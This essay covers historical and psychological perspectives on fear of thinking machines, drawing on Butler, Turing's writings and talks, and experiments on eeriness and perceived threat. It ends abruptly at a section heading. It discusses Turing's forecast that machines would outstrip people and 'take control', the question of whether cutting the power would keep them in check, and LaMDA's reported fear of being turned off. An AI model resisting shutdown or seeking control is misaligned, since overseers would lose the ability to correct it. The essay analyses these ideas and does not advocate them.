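# Should We Fear Machines That Outthink Us? The Unease About Artificial Minds and the Risk Behind It

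## The dread of thinking machines, from Samuel Butler to Alan Turing

Many people feel uneasy about the idea of a thinking machine, and the feeling is older than the electronic computer. Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand, wrote a half-joking newspaper letter about it in 1863. In 1949, when only a few digital computers existed, the mathematician Alan Turing, a surgeon and a Benedictine monk argued over it in *The Times* of London. Psychologists now measure the feeling with questionnaires and experiments, and philosophers debate what, if anything, it shows.

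Some people conclude from this unease that thinking machines cannot exist, and others that nobody should make them. Whether it supports either conclusion depends on what it responds to. Fear of heights is a rough but decent guide to the danger of falling, since it grows where a fall would hurt and fades on flat ground. Unease about thinking machines might work the same way. But it might respond to something other than danger, such as strangeness or lost prestige, and then it could be strong when machines are harmless and weak when they are dangerous.

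Most of the positions in this dispute already appear in the work of Samuel Butler and Alan Turing. Butler (1835–1902) was a sheep farmer who later became a novelist. Turing (1912–1954) was the mathematician whose idea of a universal computing machine underlies the modern computer. Both wrote with a good deal of mischief, which makes them harder to interpret than their reputation as prophets suggests.

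### Butler's letter and *Erewhon*

In 1863, four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Butler applied evolution to machinery in *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter to the *Press* of Christchurch that he signed "Cellarius". He argued that machines had developed from the lever to the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern* far faster than any plant or animal had changed. Their usefulness to people shaped their development as natural selection shapes that of living things. People were also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, which Butler expected to do for machines what intellect had done for humanity. He concluded that people were already building their successors as rulers of the earth.

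Life under these rulers sounds rather comfortable. People would stand to machines as horses and dogs stand to people, and the machines would treat them well because machines would need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. The machines would take over without cunning or battle, as more and more people spent their working lives tending them. Yet Butler ended by demanding "war to the death" against every machine, and wrote that if this was impossible, our servitude had already begun. The demand is odd because, although his humans lose their supremacy and independence, he says himself that they would probably be better off.

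Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) is set in a country whose people had a revolution and destroyed most of their machines long before the narrator arrives. The narrator finds and translates a book that explains why.

Butler disowned any reading of this as prophecy almost at once. In *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, a letter to Darwin, he called the theory that machines would supplant humanity "obviously absurd" and claimed to have worked it out "for mere fun". He had wanted to show how easily a little ingenuity makes an absurd proposition plausible, and his target was a work of theology, Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion* of 1736. He had a motive for playing the argument down, since he was assuring Darwin that he had not meant to laugh at him, but the warning about method is fair whatever the motive. Speaking of a "mechanical kingdom" does not establish that machines will displace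 anyone. The analogy with living species would have to extend to reproduction, and Butler admitted in his original letter of 1863 that no machine could then reproduce without human hands.

### What Turing meant by thinking

Butler's machines win without much thinking. Before Turing could ask about machines that do think, he had to decide what thinking would mean for a machine. In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, published in the philosophy journal *Mind*, he declined to define the word. He thought that relying on ordinary usage would turn the question "Can machines think?" into an opinion poll, so he replaced the question with a game.

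In the original version of Turing's game, a man and a woman in another room type answers to an interrogator's questions, so the interrogator can't judge them by voice or appearance. The interrogator knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper the machine's opponent is a man, and the game becomes the familiar contest between a person and a computer. The questions can cover anything people can discuss in writing, and Turing's examples include a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem.

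In this behavioural sense, a machine thinks if it does what a thinking person does, whatever goes on inside it. Turing treated winning the game as sufficient for thinking, but not necessary. He granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, yet lose because it differs so much from human thought. If a machine could win, this objection would not matter. He also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questions.

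Geoffrey Jefferson, professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, where Turing also worked, argued that behaviour alone could not make a machine equal to a brain. In the Lister Oration, a public lecture he gave in June 1949, he said a machine would have to write a sonnet or compose a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. It would also have to feel pleasure at its successes and grief when its valves fused, not merely signal them.

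Turing replied that, taken to its extreme, this standard would let us be certain that a machine or a person thinks only by being that machine or person. Since nobody can live by such a rule, we settle for "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He then imagined an oral examination in which a machine defends a line of its own sonnet. The examiner suggests replacing "a summer's day" with "a winter's day", and the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. When the examiner brings up Christmas, the machine objects that the phrase means a typical winter's day. If the machine kept answering this well, Turing doubted that Jefferson would still call its performance "an easy contrivance".

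The reply works against the claim that behaviour can never be good evidence of thought. It works less well against a more modest objection Jefferson could have made, which is that we don't judge other people by behaviour alone, because we also know they are built and born as we are. Turing accepted that there was a mystery about consciousness, but thought he could answer his own question without solving it.

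### The "heads in the sand" objection

Most of the 1950 paper consists of objections and replies. Turing mockingly called the second objection, the one about dread, "heads in the sand." It reads, "The consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful ..."

Turing conceded that few people express this dread so openly, but he thought it affects most of those who consider the question at all. He said we like to believe that humanity is superior to the rest of creation, and would prefer that superiority to be necessary, because then we could not lose our "commanding position". He suggested that intellectuals feel this more strongly than others because they value the power of thinking more highly and are more inclined to base human superiority on it. He saw the same wish behind the popularity of the theological objection, which holds that God gives souls only to human beings. He also saw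 some of it in mathematicians. Logic shows that any given machine must fail on certain questions, and Turing admitted that finding such a failure gives a real feeling of superiority. But he called this a "petty triumph" over a single machine, since other, cleverer machines might follow.

Turing thought the argument was not substantial enough to need refuting. He suggested that consolation would suit the objector better, perhaps in the transmigration of souls. In a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, he had been blunter about an earlier version of the objection, calling it purely emotional. He thought that argument would do little against it, though actually producing the machines might have some effect.

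Finding wounded pride behind the belief that machines cannot think does not refute the belief, because a person can hold a true belief for a bad motive. Turing seems to have understood this, since he answered the other objections on their merits. His remark about intellectuals was a guess for which he offered no evidence, but such claims can be tested, as psychologists have since tested whether people redefine what is human when machines come close.

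### The two talks of 1951

In 1951, Turing prepared two talks for BBC radio that strongly suggest he saw something to dread in thinking machines, though his other writing on the subject might give the opposite impression.

He gave the first on 15 May 1951. *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses* (Jones, 2016), a history of early BBC broadcasts on machine intelligence, describes it as one of a series of five talks by British computer pioneers, in which listeners heard several times that they should not credit computers with minds of their own. The mathematician Douglas Hartree told them that the machine carries out its instructions blindly and without thinking. Max Newman, Turing's colleague at Manchester, made a similar point a week before Turing spoke.

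Turing disagreed with this in *Can Digital Computers Think?*. He accepted that a computer does only what we order it to do, but argued that we need not know what we are doing when we give the order, just as a gardener can grow a plant from seed without understanding germination. He also discussed what he called irrational arguments against thinking machines. Many people, he said, oppose the idea simply because they do not like it. He could see why, since such a machine might turn out to be cleverer than its makers, "and then where should we be?" Even if we could keep the machines under control by cutting the electricity whenever it mattered, he said, we would "as a species, feel greatly humbled".

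Turing compared the prospect with the possibility that pigs or rats might one day overtake us. Hardly anyone disputes that this could happen in principle, he said, but it does not trouble us, because we have lived with pigs and rats for a long time without seeing them grow much cleverer, and we expect that it would take millions of years. He thought the danger from machines was nearer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. He called it "remote but not astronomically remote" and something that "can give us anxiety". Speakers on this subject customarily offered the comfort that some human trait could never be imitated by a machine. Turing said he could offer no such comfort, because he believed that no such limits exist.

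Turing (1951) went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. Most of the talk describes how a schoolmaster might educate a machine using two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. At the end, Turing considered what would happen if the project succeeded. He expected intellectuals to oppose it for fear of losing their jobs, but thought they would probably be mistaken, since they would have plenty to do trying to keep their intelligence up to the machines' standard. Once machine thinking had started, he thought, it would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he concluded, and referred his audience to *Erewhon*.

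Turing gave reasons for expecting machines to become cleverer than people and to keep improving, an idea on which the statistician I. J. Good later built his argument about an "intelligence explosion". But Turing's "therefore" also depends on cleverness leading to control, and he did not explain how it would, or why the machines would want control. The keys for pleasure and pain would lead his machines to treat some outcomes as desirable and others as undesirable, which is at least the beginning of an answer, but he did not connect the two passages.

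Turing brushed dread aside in 1950, and a year later he told radio listeners that they had something to be anxious about. On a close reading, the two positions are consistent. When Turing called some arguments irrational, he was judging them as arguments about whether machines could be made to think. Disliking that idea is an irrational reason to reject it, because our likes have no bearing on what a machine can do. But the dislike may be quite reasonable as a reaction if the idea is true, and Turing never said that there was nothing to dread.

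### How seriously Turing meant it

Another way to remove the tension is to suppose that the alarming passages are jokes. *Irony with a Point*, Gonçalves's study in *Philosophy & Technology*, offers the most developed version of this view. Gonçalves reads the passages as satire, meaning irony that makes a point, aimed at chauvinists of all kinds and above all at intellectuals who might give up independent thought to protect their power. On this reading, Turing looked forward to seeing the intellectuals humbled. Machines would take over work that people call intellectual, which would reveal that the work was mechanical. The intellectuals would become ordinary people, and machines that individuals taught at home would help spread power more evenly.

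In a lecture to the London Mathematical Society in February 1947, Turing divided those who would work with the new computer into "masters", who plan its programs, and "servants", who feed it cards. He expected the machine to replace both in time. But he saw a real danger that the masters would refuse to let it, and would surround their work with mystery and "well chosen gibberish" whenever anyone made a dangerous suggestion. When a reporter from *The Times* asked him about Jefferson's sonnet, Turing said that the comparison was a little unfair, because another machine would better appreciate a sonnet written by a machine. A friend from his Cambridge college recalled that Turing often mixed joking with seriousness.

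Gonçalves still holds that Turing sincerely believed in the possibilities he described, and none of this justifies reading the passages only as irony. The forecasts support Gonçalves, since someone who is only teasing does not usually specify a storage capacity, a percentage and a number of minutes. Turing also returned to the theme every year from 1947 to 1951, addressing mathematicians, civil servants, newspaper readers and radio audiences, and in the BBC series he did not offer the reassurance that other speakers gave.

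The claim about the target is more doubtful. Turing mentions intellectuals in the 1950 paper and in the "heretical" talk, but not in the corresponding passage of *Can Digital Computers Think?* There he says that "many people" dislike the idea, and the machines would humble the whole species. The ending of the "heretical" talk, in which machines take control, also fits poorly with a hope that they would spread power among human beings, since ordinary people would not have control either. Turing probably enjoyed the discomfort of his more pompous colleagues and also meant what he said about the machines. In any case, a joke can contain a sound argument. Butler called his own argument absurd and Turing cited the result with apparent approval, but neither fact shows whether machines will eventually take control.

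### Three arguments in one objection

The objector in Turing's 1950 paper says that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful. At least three different arguments start from this claim, and they should be treated differently.

Turing answered the version that uses dreadfulness as evidence:

1. If machines could think, the consequences would be dreadful.
2. Therefore machines cannot think.

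The conclusion does not follow unless nothing dreadful is possible, and earthquakes and plagues show that dreadful things happen. The phrase "hope and believe" makes this gap easy to miss because it joins two attitudes that need different kinds of reasons. The badness of an outcome is an excellent reason to hope that it will not happen, but no reason to believe that it cannot.

A religious person might try to repair the argument by saying that God would not allow such a thing, which may be why Turing saw a link with theology. But then the conclusion rests on the belief about God, which needs its own defence. Or one might say that thinking machines will never exist because people will refuse to build what they dread. This at most supports a prediction about what people will do, and doesn't show what machines could do. It also undermines itself, because people who have persuaded themselves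 that thinking machines are impossible have no reason to refrain from trying to build them.

Someone else may start from the same dread and arrive at a policy:

1. If people build machines that think, the consequences will be dreadful.
2. People are able to refrain from building them.
3. People should refrain from what would have dreadful consequences, unless refraining would be worse.
4. Therefore people should not build machines that think.

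This argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject a premise. Butler had already identified the weakness in the second when he wrote that a race unable to give up its machines is already enslaved to them. On the third, Turing named one benefit we would lose by refraining. He believed that trying to make a thinking machine would greatly help us find out how we think. Otherwise he hardly engaged with the argument. In the "heretical" talk he expected great opposition to the construction of such machines, unless religious toleration had advanced since the days of Galileo. The comparison is unfair to the opponents, because Galileo's critics rejected a claim about how the heavens already were, while people can oppose building a new kind of machine, and the change it would bring to the world, without denying any fact.

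The dread can also serve as a warning:

1. People may well build machines that think.
2. If they do, the consequences could be dreadful unless people prepare.
3. Preparing can make those consequences less dreadful.
4. Therefore people should prepare.

Turing supplied the first premise without hesitation, and his sentence about control supplied much of the second. He offered almost nothing on the third. He mentioned the power switch only in passing, to say that we should feel humbled even if it worked, and he did not ask whether it would. The closest he came to recommending any other precaution was advising intellectuals to keep their wits up.

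His reply doesn't refute the policy or the warning, because neither uses the dreadfulness of thinking machines as evidence about whether they are possible. Both depend on such machines being possible, so they suit people who agree with Turing rather than those he mocked for burying their heads in the sand. A person can accept both by wanting to delay the machines and to prepare in case the delay fails.

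In practice, speakers move from one of these arguments to another. In the same lecture in which he required a thinking machine to feel emotions, Jefferson complained that the idea of thinking machines lends itself to political dogmas hostile to human happiness and erodes religious beliefs that had been mainstays of conduct. Those would be effects of people *believing* that machines think, and they could follow whether or not any machine ever does. They might be a reason to speak carefully, but they aren't evidence about machines.

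### What the dread is about

The policy and the warning both depend on the word "dreadful", which has not yet been defined. It can refer to at least three reactions, and Turing touched on each.

Eeriness is the feeling that something is creepy or unnerving. People can feel it without believing that the thing will do any harm, and they may be unable to say what is wrong. Turing expected machines in human shape to be eerie. He hoped that nobody would put great effort into copying the human body, because the results would have "something like the unpleasant quality of artificial flowers". He thought thinking machines belonged in a different category. He associated eeriness with bodies and faces, and did not consider whether a mind that communicated only through typed words might also be eerie.

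Injured standing is the sense of losing one's rank. Turing thought the heads-in-the-sand objection came mostly from this feeling. Butler's letter, in which humans become the machines' well-kept pets, is mostly about it too. Turing's remark about the power switch separates injured standing from danger. If the switch always worked and the machines never escaped control, the danger would be gone, but we would still feel humbled.

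Fear of harm is the belief that machines may hurt people or take away their control over their own affairs, together with any feeling that accompanies it. A machine can cause such harm without outwitting anyone. Two weeks before Turing's broadcast, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication), spoke on the BBC about how the new machines would affect industry. Jones credits him with seeing that they were arriving in a world of conflicting interests and unequal power, where some people could turn them against others. A machine that cost a few hundred pounds would compete with a single labourer, and Wiener saw that this made a strong economic case for using it.

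These reactions support different conclusions. Eeriness may be a good reason to design machines differently, which is roughly how Turing used it, but on its own it is a poor reason to fear them. Injured standing may be a real loss, and some people might think it bad enough to forgo the machines, but they could suffer it even if the machines were perfectly safe. Only fear of harm involves a belief that the machines are dangerous, so only it can be mistaken about danger.

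The two senses of "think" matter here as well. Turing forecast that machines would outstrip us, talk among themselves and take over, and a machine that felt nothing could do all of this. Jefferson's claim that no arrangement of valves could ever grieve, even if true, therefore offers no comfort to someone who fears harm. It might greatly comfort someone who worries about human rank, because felt thought would remain ours alone.

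## What people find unsettling in a machine mind

Research on eerie machines began with their bodies and faces. In 1970 Masahiro Mori, a Japanese professor of robotics, suggested that people like robots more as they look more human, until the robots look almost human but not quite. At that point people find them unnerving and like them less. Mori called this dip the "uncanny valley" and supposed that people would warm again to a robot that looked perfectly human.

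Mori meant the uncanny valley as a guideline for designers, not a scientific theory, as Stein and MacDorman point out in *After confronting one uncanny valley, another awaits*. Designers took the advice, and many now give robots stylised or childlike faces. The scientific evidence is less clear. Diel, Weigelt and Macdorman (2022) screened 468 studies and kept 72 for *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables*, and noted that researchers still did not agree on the theory or the methods. Mara, Appel and Gnambs (2022) pooled 49 studies with 3,556 participants in *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* and called the earlier findings inconclusive.

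A humanlike face might also unsettle people because of what it suggests about the machine's mind. Psychologists who study how people perceive minds distinguish agency, the capacity to plan, act and control oneself, from experience, the capacity to sense and feel things such as pain, hunger or fear. People credit adult humans with both, but machines with some agency and hardly any experience.

### A computer that feels hunger and fear

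Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, proposed that people find humanlike robots unnerving because the robots' faces make them seem able to feel. At subway stations and campus dining halls in Cambridge, Massachusetts, they showed people a twelve-second video of a robot called Kaspar. Some viewers saw its face, and others saw only its wiring from behind. The viewers then rated how "uneasy", "unnerved" and "creeped out" they felt, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely).

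Unease averaged 1.77 among people who saw the robot Kaspar's face and 1.32 among those who saw its wiring, so even the face barely troubled most people. Those who saw the face also thought Kaspar more capable of feeling pain and fear, though no more capable of planning. The more capable of feeling people thought the robot was, the more uneasy they were, but how capable of planning they thought it was made no difference to their unease.

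That was only a correlation, and the experimenters knew which video each person was watching. So in their second experiment Gray and Wegner showed no face and instead gave 45 people, with an average age of 19, a written description of "the Delta-Cray supercomputer". In one version it was "like a normal computer, but much more powerful". In another it could plan ahead, control itself and act independently, and in the last it could feel some form of hunger, fear and other emotions.

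Unease averaged 1.22 for the ordinary computer, 1.36 for the one that planned and acted, and 3.27 for the one that felt. A gap of almost two points is very large on a scale that spans only four. The planning computer hardly unsettled participants, even though they believed in its abilities, rating its agency at 3.97 out of 5, against 1.83 for the ordinary one. Judging by these ratings, people would find a machine that met Jefferson's standard and really felt grief much creepier than one that fell short of it.

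Gray and Wegner then reversed the experiment. They showed 44 people a picture of a man. Some read that he was normal, some that he could not plan or set goals, and some that he could not feel pain, pleasure or fear. Unease scores were 2.88 for the man without feelings, 1.98 for the man who couldn't plan, and 1.88 for the normal man. The "zombies" in the paper's title are philosophers' imaginary beings that behave like ordinary people but have no conscious experience.

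### The clash with expectations

Gray and Wegner explain both results by people's deep-rooted expectation that humans feel and machines do not. People become uneasy when something violates that expectation. If this is right, a machine can unsettle people just by seeming to feel, without doing or threatening anything.

One of Gray and Wegner's own checks complicates their explanation. They asked 28 other people how well words for agency and words for experience characterise typical humans and typical computers. If people think experience, or feeling, is what sets humans apart, the gap between humans and computers should have been wider for the experience words than for the agency words, but it was not. Gray and Wegner concluded that what people say about minds differs from what they expect at a deeper, emotional level. They may be right, but their theory then rests on an expectation that people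 did not report when asked. The check was also weak, because computers averaged 1.26 on an 11-point scale, which left little room for any difference to show.

Danger could also explain some of the unease. A man who feels neither fear nor pain might seem dangerous as well as odd, and Gray and Wegner mention psychopaths. A computer that gets hungry might want something. They did not ask participants whether they expected harm, and someone who did might well tick "uneasy". I think danger is the less likely explanation for the computer, because participants gave the feeling computer no more agency than the ordinary one, so they apparently did not imagine it acting on its hunger. Danger could still explain the unease about the man, whose ability to plan and act seemed largely intact.

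### The uncanny valley of mind

The uncanny valley of mind is the hypothesis that machines become unsettling when their mental abilities, and not only their looks, seem too human. Jan-Philipp Stein and Peter Ohler gave it this name, now the usual one, in *Venturing into the Uncanny Valley of Mind* (2017). They showed 92 people in virtual reality the same recorded scene, in which two digital characters have an emotional and sympathetic conversation. They varied only what they told participants about the characters, which was that either people or computers controlled them and that they either followed a script or acted for themselves.

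According to the summary in *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026), people found the characters eerier when they believed the characters were autonomous AIs than when they believed humans controlled them, although the characters seemed equally humanlike and attractive in both cases. Everyone saw the same pictures, so looks cannot explain the difference. But the result separates feeling from agency less cleanly than the Delta-Cray experiment does. Autonomy may have mattered because the sympathy a scripted character shows belongs to whoever wrote the script.

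Later work suggests that agency also plays some part in eeriness. When Markus Appel and colleagues tested written descriptions of robots in 2020, robots that could feel were the eeriest, followed by robots that could plan and act, and then robots that served only as tools. In *Stay Back, Clever Thing!* (2019), Stein, Liebold and Ohler linked aversion to autonomous technology with people's control over the situation and with worries about human uniqueness. If control matters, the aversion isn't purely a reaction to strangeness, because people have more reason to fear a machine they cannot control.

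Some people feel the aversion more than others. In *Aversion against machines with complex mental abilities*, Grundke, Appel and Stein (2024) tested who feels it most, first with 391 German speakers and then with 617 Americans. Participants read about a robot called Ellix. In one version, Ellix is a useful tool that follows instructions and cannot learn or make complex decisions. In the other, it has a personality, self-control and morality, plans ahead, acts independently, and truly feels hunger, fear, pain and pleasure.

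On a scale from 1 to 7, the Germans gave Ellix an average eeriness score of 3.38 when it was described as having a mind and 1.91 when it was described as a tool. The American scores were 3.78 and 2.40. Both gaps are substantial, but even the robot with a mind scored below the middle of the scale. Because the description changed so much at once, these results don't show whether Ellix's feelings, its independence or the combination made it seem eerier.

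Participants had also answered questions about their general attitude to robots before they read the descriptions. People with more negative attitudes found both robots eerier, and the difference in eeriness between the two was larger for them. Among the Americans, these attitudes accounted for about 28 per cent of the variation in eeriness, while whether Ellix was described as having a mind accounted for about 12 per cent. People who enjoy working with technical systems reacted less strongly, though they too found the robot with a mind eerier.

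Grundke and colleagues expected religious belief to matter because a humanlike mind in a machine might offend people who regard humanity as the pride of creation. More religious participants found both robots eerier in the German sample but not in the American one, and religion did not widen the gap in eeriness between the two robots in either sample. Both samples scored low on religiosity, so this is weak evidence against the idea.

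### Looks against minds

Karl MacDorman, Stein's co-author on the comment about the two valleys, doubts that perceiving a mind in a machine explains the original uncanny valley. In *Does Mind Perception Explain the Uncanny Valley?* (2024), he combined a new experiment with a meta-regression, a statistical method for investigating why effects are larger in some studies than in others. According to Jang and colleagues' summary, he found that a machine's appearance often affects eeriness more than the feelings a description attributes to it. When people could see the machine as well as read about it, the effect of the description became negligible.

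Other evidence also favours appearance as the explanation. Diel and MacDorman (2021), in *Creepy cats and strange high houses*, compared the predictions of nine classes of theory with the ratings 136 people gave to ten kinds of image. Their results support a theory based on how people process the arrangement of features. They also note that entities modelled on animals can produce the uncanny feeling. Gray and Wegner's theory does not easily explain this, because people already assume that a cat can feel. Gray and Wegner acknowledge that monkeys show the uncanny valley too, and conclude that perceived mind cannot always be its cause.

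Defenders of the mind account can reply that faces are among the main things that make a robot seem to feel, so comparing the effect of a robot's looks with that of a sentence about its inner life may underestimate how much perceived feeling matters. Yam et al. (2021) also discuss the view that humanoid robots unnerve people because they seem to have humanlike minds. Jang and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing humanoid robots' apparent feelings made them less uncanny.

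The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't explain the cats and monkeys. Eeriness probably has two sources. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Stein and others in which a complex AI was eerie with or without a human body, while a simple algorithm was eerie only with one. MacDorman accepts that perceived mind remains important for AI without a body, and expects its influence to grow. His criticism therefore weakens the mind account of humanlike robots much more than it weakens the result about the Delta-Cray, which had no face.

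### Corion and the perception of threat

These experiments all measured eeriness, whereas Pauketat and colleagues asked whether people expect harm. In four experiments with 2,702 American adults, they described an imaginary assistant called Corion, which does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information. They varied its autonomy (its capacity to govern itself) and its sentience (its capacity to sense and feel).

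The autonomous Corion can turn itself on at any time and acts independently of others. When a cool breeze lowers the room's temperature, it switches itself on, abandons its calculations and decides to read about wind and heat. Without autonomy, Corion stays off until somebody needs another calculation. The sentient Corion has moods and emotions and takes intense pleasure in the same breeze, while the version without sentience feels nothing. Every participant also read about a working day on which Corion gets blamed for a mistake and has to work overtime.

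Participants then rated three statements about AI in general, such as "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Experiments 1 and 2 each varied one trait, and the other two varied both. The table gives the effects on perceived harm. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two group means, measured in standard deviations, and 0.2 is conventionally considered small.

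| Experiment | Participants | Effect of autonomy | Effect of sentience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Increase, *d* = 0.28 | Not varied |
| 2 | 256 | Not varied | Increase, *d* = 0.32 |
| 3 | 741 | Increase, about 1% of the variation | No significant effect |
| 4 | 1,451 | Increase, about 0.3% of the variation | No significant effect |

Pauketat and colleagues conclude that autonomy increases perceived threat more than sentience does. Autonomy did have the more consistent effect, raising perceived harm in every experiment that varied it. But the effects are small, and when the two were tested in separate experiments, sentience had a slightly larger effect. The claim depends on Experiments 3 and 4. In Experiment 4, the largest, the effect of autonomy was about a tenth of a standard deviation and only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.043). A significant effect of autonomy alongside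 a non-significant effect of sentience doesn't establish that the two effects differ.

In the pooled analysis, sentience had a larger average effect than autonomy (0.90 against 0.70). But that analysis combines perceived harm with six other outcomes, including how much mind people saw in Corion and how well they thought AIs deserve to be treated, so it does not settle which of the two affects perceived harm more.

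Describing Corion as sentient made AI seem more harmful in Experiment 2, but not later, when the descriptions also stated whether Corion was autonomous. Participants in Experiment 2 read nothing about its autonomy and seem to have inferred it from sentience. Those who read that Corion could feel rated it about 37 points more autonomous, on a 100-point scale, than those who read that it could not. Corion's ability to feel may therefore have seemed threatening mainly because people assumed that it would also act for itself. Pauketat and colleagues report exploratory analyses that fit this explanation, though they also mention that ChatGPT had become famous by the time of Experiment 3.

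More perceived harm did not lead to more support for bans on advanced AI. Autonomy had no effect on that support in any experiment. Sentience increased it in Experiment 2, reduced it in Experiment 3 and made no difference in Experiment 4. The assistant used its autonomy to read about the weather, and people might react more strongly if it did something worse.

### Eeriness and perceived threat

Gray and Wegner found that agency hardly mattered and feeling mattered enormously, while Pauketat and colleagues found that autonomy had the more consistent influence. These findings are compatible because Gray and Wegner asked how creepy a particular computer was, and Pauketat and colleagues asked whether AI may hurt people. Someone can find a hungry computer creepy without expecting it to hurt anyone, or expect harm from software that chooses its own goals without finding it creepy. Most likely,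 apparent feeling makes a machine eerie, while apparent independence makes it seem threatening.

That reading still needs a direct test, in which the same people rate both eeriness and harm. Gray and Wegner did not measure perceived harm, and Pauketat and colleagues did not measure eeriness. Their machines also differed in ways that could account for part of the contrast. Corion changed its own goals, which goes further than the Delta-Cray's planning and self-control. The Delta-Cray also felt hunger and fear, whereas Corion's feelings were mostly pleasant, such as enjoying the breeze.

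The two reactions are related. Grundke and colleagues measured attitudes to robots with a questionnaire that includes the statement that robots will dominate society in the future. People who scored high on the questionnaire also found Ellix eerier, with correlations of 0.43 in the German sample and 0.53 in the American one. Believing that robots are a menace may make them feel creepy, or finding them creepy may encourage the belief.

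If the distinction holds, though, people could easily fail to find the machines Turing warned about eerie, because those machines would not need to feel anything. They resemble the Delta-Cray that scored 1.36, whereas a harmless companion program that said it was afraid of the dark would probably score much higher.

### Imaginary machines and real conversations

Gray and Wegner suggested in 2012 that a sophisticated chatbot might be unnerving if it conveyed emotions. Such chatbots now exist. In June 2022 a Google engineer claimed that the company's conversational AI, LaMDA, was sentient. LaMDA's professed fear of being turned off caused both fascination and unease.

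Jang and colleagues came closer to this situation than the written descriptions did. They had 193 Korean university students chat with Cure, an AI counsellor with scripted messages, by choosing from prepared replies. Cure appeared as either a photograph of a woman or a faceless device. It gave facts about problems such as academic stress, related a painful experience someone else had told it about, or presented that experience and the feelings as its own.

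With the faceless device, students felt closest to Cure when it relayed someone else's experience, and less close when it claimed the pain as its own. Trust followed the same pattern. With the woman's photograph, ratings generally rose as Cure confided more. This fits the idea that people are unsettled by a clash of expectations, since personal suffering matches a human face better than a faceless device. The simpler idea that people recoil from any machine that claims to feel doesn't fit the results with the photograph.

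Jang and colleagues measured closeness and trust, not eeriness, and people can trust a counsellor less without finding it creepy. After a suspicious burst of submissions, they also excluded 21 responses from the condition in which the faceless Cure passed on someone else's experience, which was the condition with the highest ratings. And a script with reply buttons is different from an open conversation with a chatbot.

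Written descriptions let researchers vary a machine's mind while keeping everything else the same, and give it abilities that no existing machine has. Grundke and colleagues accept that this control makes the experiments less realistic. They told readers as fact that Ellix truly feels, but nobody who talks to a real chatbot gets that assurance. The experiments can therefore show how people react when they suppose that a machine feels, but not whether they would suppose it of a machine they met, or whether the reaction would last through a month of using one.

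This is a serious limitation for Mori's question about physically present robots. It matters less for unease at the *idea* of a thinking machine, since Butler's readers and Turing's radio audience also had only descriptions to react to.

A larger gap is that none of the machines in these experiments is described as more intelligent than people. The descriptions of the Delta-Cray, Ellix and Corion differ in what the machine feels and how independently it acts. Pauketat and colleagues list intelligence among the capacities that researchers should study next. The closest example is the ordinary Delta-Cray, "much more powerful" than a normal computer, which caused the least unease of all. But its readers probably pictured a faster calculator rather than a machine that could outwit them.

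## Whether humans lose something when they are not the only thinkers

Imagine a machine that outthinks everyone, feels nothing, looks like a filing cabinet and always stops when someone cuts the power. Judging by the experiments on eeriness, few people would find it creepy, and it would not endanger anyone. Turing still expected people to mind, because it would humble them as a species. Some people go further and hold that humanity should not share the capacity to think with anything it builds, however safe. Their argument needs at least these steps:

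1. The capacity to think gives human beings their standing.
2. Human beings keep that standing only while they are the only thinkers, or the best.
3. Thinking machines would end that position.
4. People should not build anything that would cost humanity its standing.
5. Therefore people should not build thinking machines.

The argument doesn't prove its conclusion because it uses "standing" in two senses. The word can mean moral standing, which a being has if others must take its interests into account for its own sake. It can also mean rank. A captain demoted to lieutenant loses rank but not moral standing, so beating him is no more acceptable than before. Premise 2 sounds right if "standing" means rank, since nobody stays the best once something better arrives. Premise 4 sounds right if it means moral standing, since losing that would be a catastrophe.

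### People who reason very little

If "standing" means moral standing throughout the argument, the first premise implies that newborn babies and people with advanced dementia or severe cognitive disabilities have less of it, because they reason very little. Yet almost everyone believes that hurting them is at least as wrong as hurting someone who reasons very well.

A defender of the argument can answer that people who reason little still belong to a species whose members normally reason. But then standing comes from belonging to the species, and machines cannot take it away, because building them does not change anyone's species. The defender could instead say that people who reason little have less standing, which few defenders of human dignity would accept.

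The philosopher Peter Singer uses the same cases for a different purpose. In *Animal Liberation* (1975) he popularised the word "speciesism" for a bias towards the interests of one's own species. He argues that because some humans reason less well than some animals, the ability to reason cannot explain why every human counts for more than every animal. In his view, a being is entitled to consideration because it can suffer. Eva Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, objects strongly to such comparisons. She bases her daughter's standing on relationships of care, on being "some mother's child". On both views, no one loses moral standing when a machine learns to reason.

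### A cleverer neighbour

The mathematician John von Neumann could calculate better than nearly everyone in Princeton, and nobody concluded that his neighbours had less right to vote or receive hospital care. If living near a cleverer person does not reduce anyone's moral worth, it is hard to see why the existence of a cleverer machine would.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people judge how well they do something by how well others do it, so self-esteem depends on what sets them apart. He imagined a man in an isolated mountain village who sinks 15 basketball shots out of 150, while everyone else sinks one. He and the other villagers think he is very good, until the professional player Jerry West comes along. The man still shoots as well as before, but he can't think of his shooting in the same way.

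This is the best argument for taking loss of rank seriously. If people take pride in being the cleverest things on earth, they will lose something real when a cleverer machine arrives, even if it treats them perfectly. Nozick also suggested that people value many different things, as the villager could by taking up the violin, so that no single comparison determines anyone's worth.

### What people value after a machine wins

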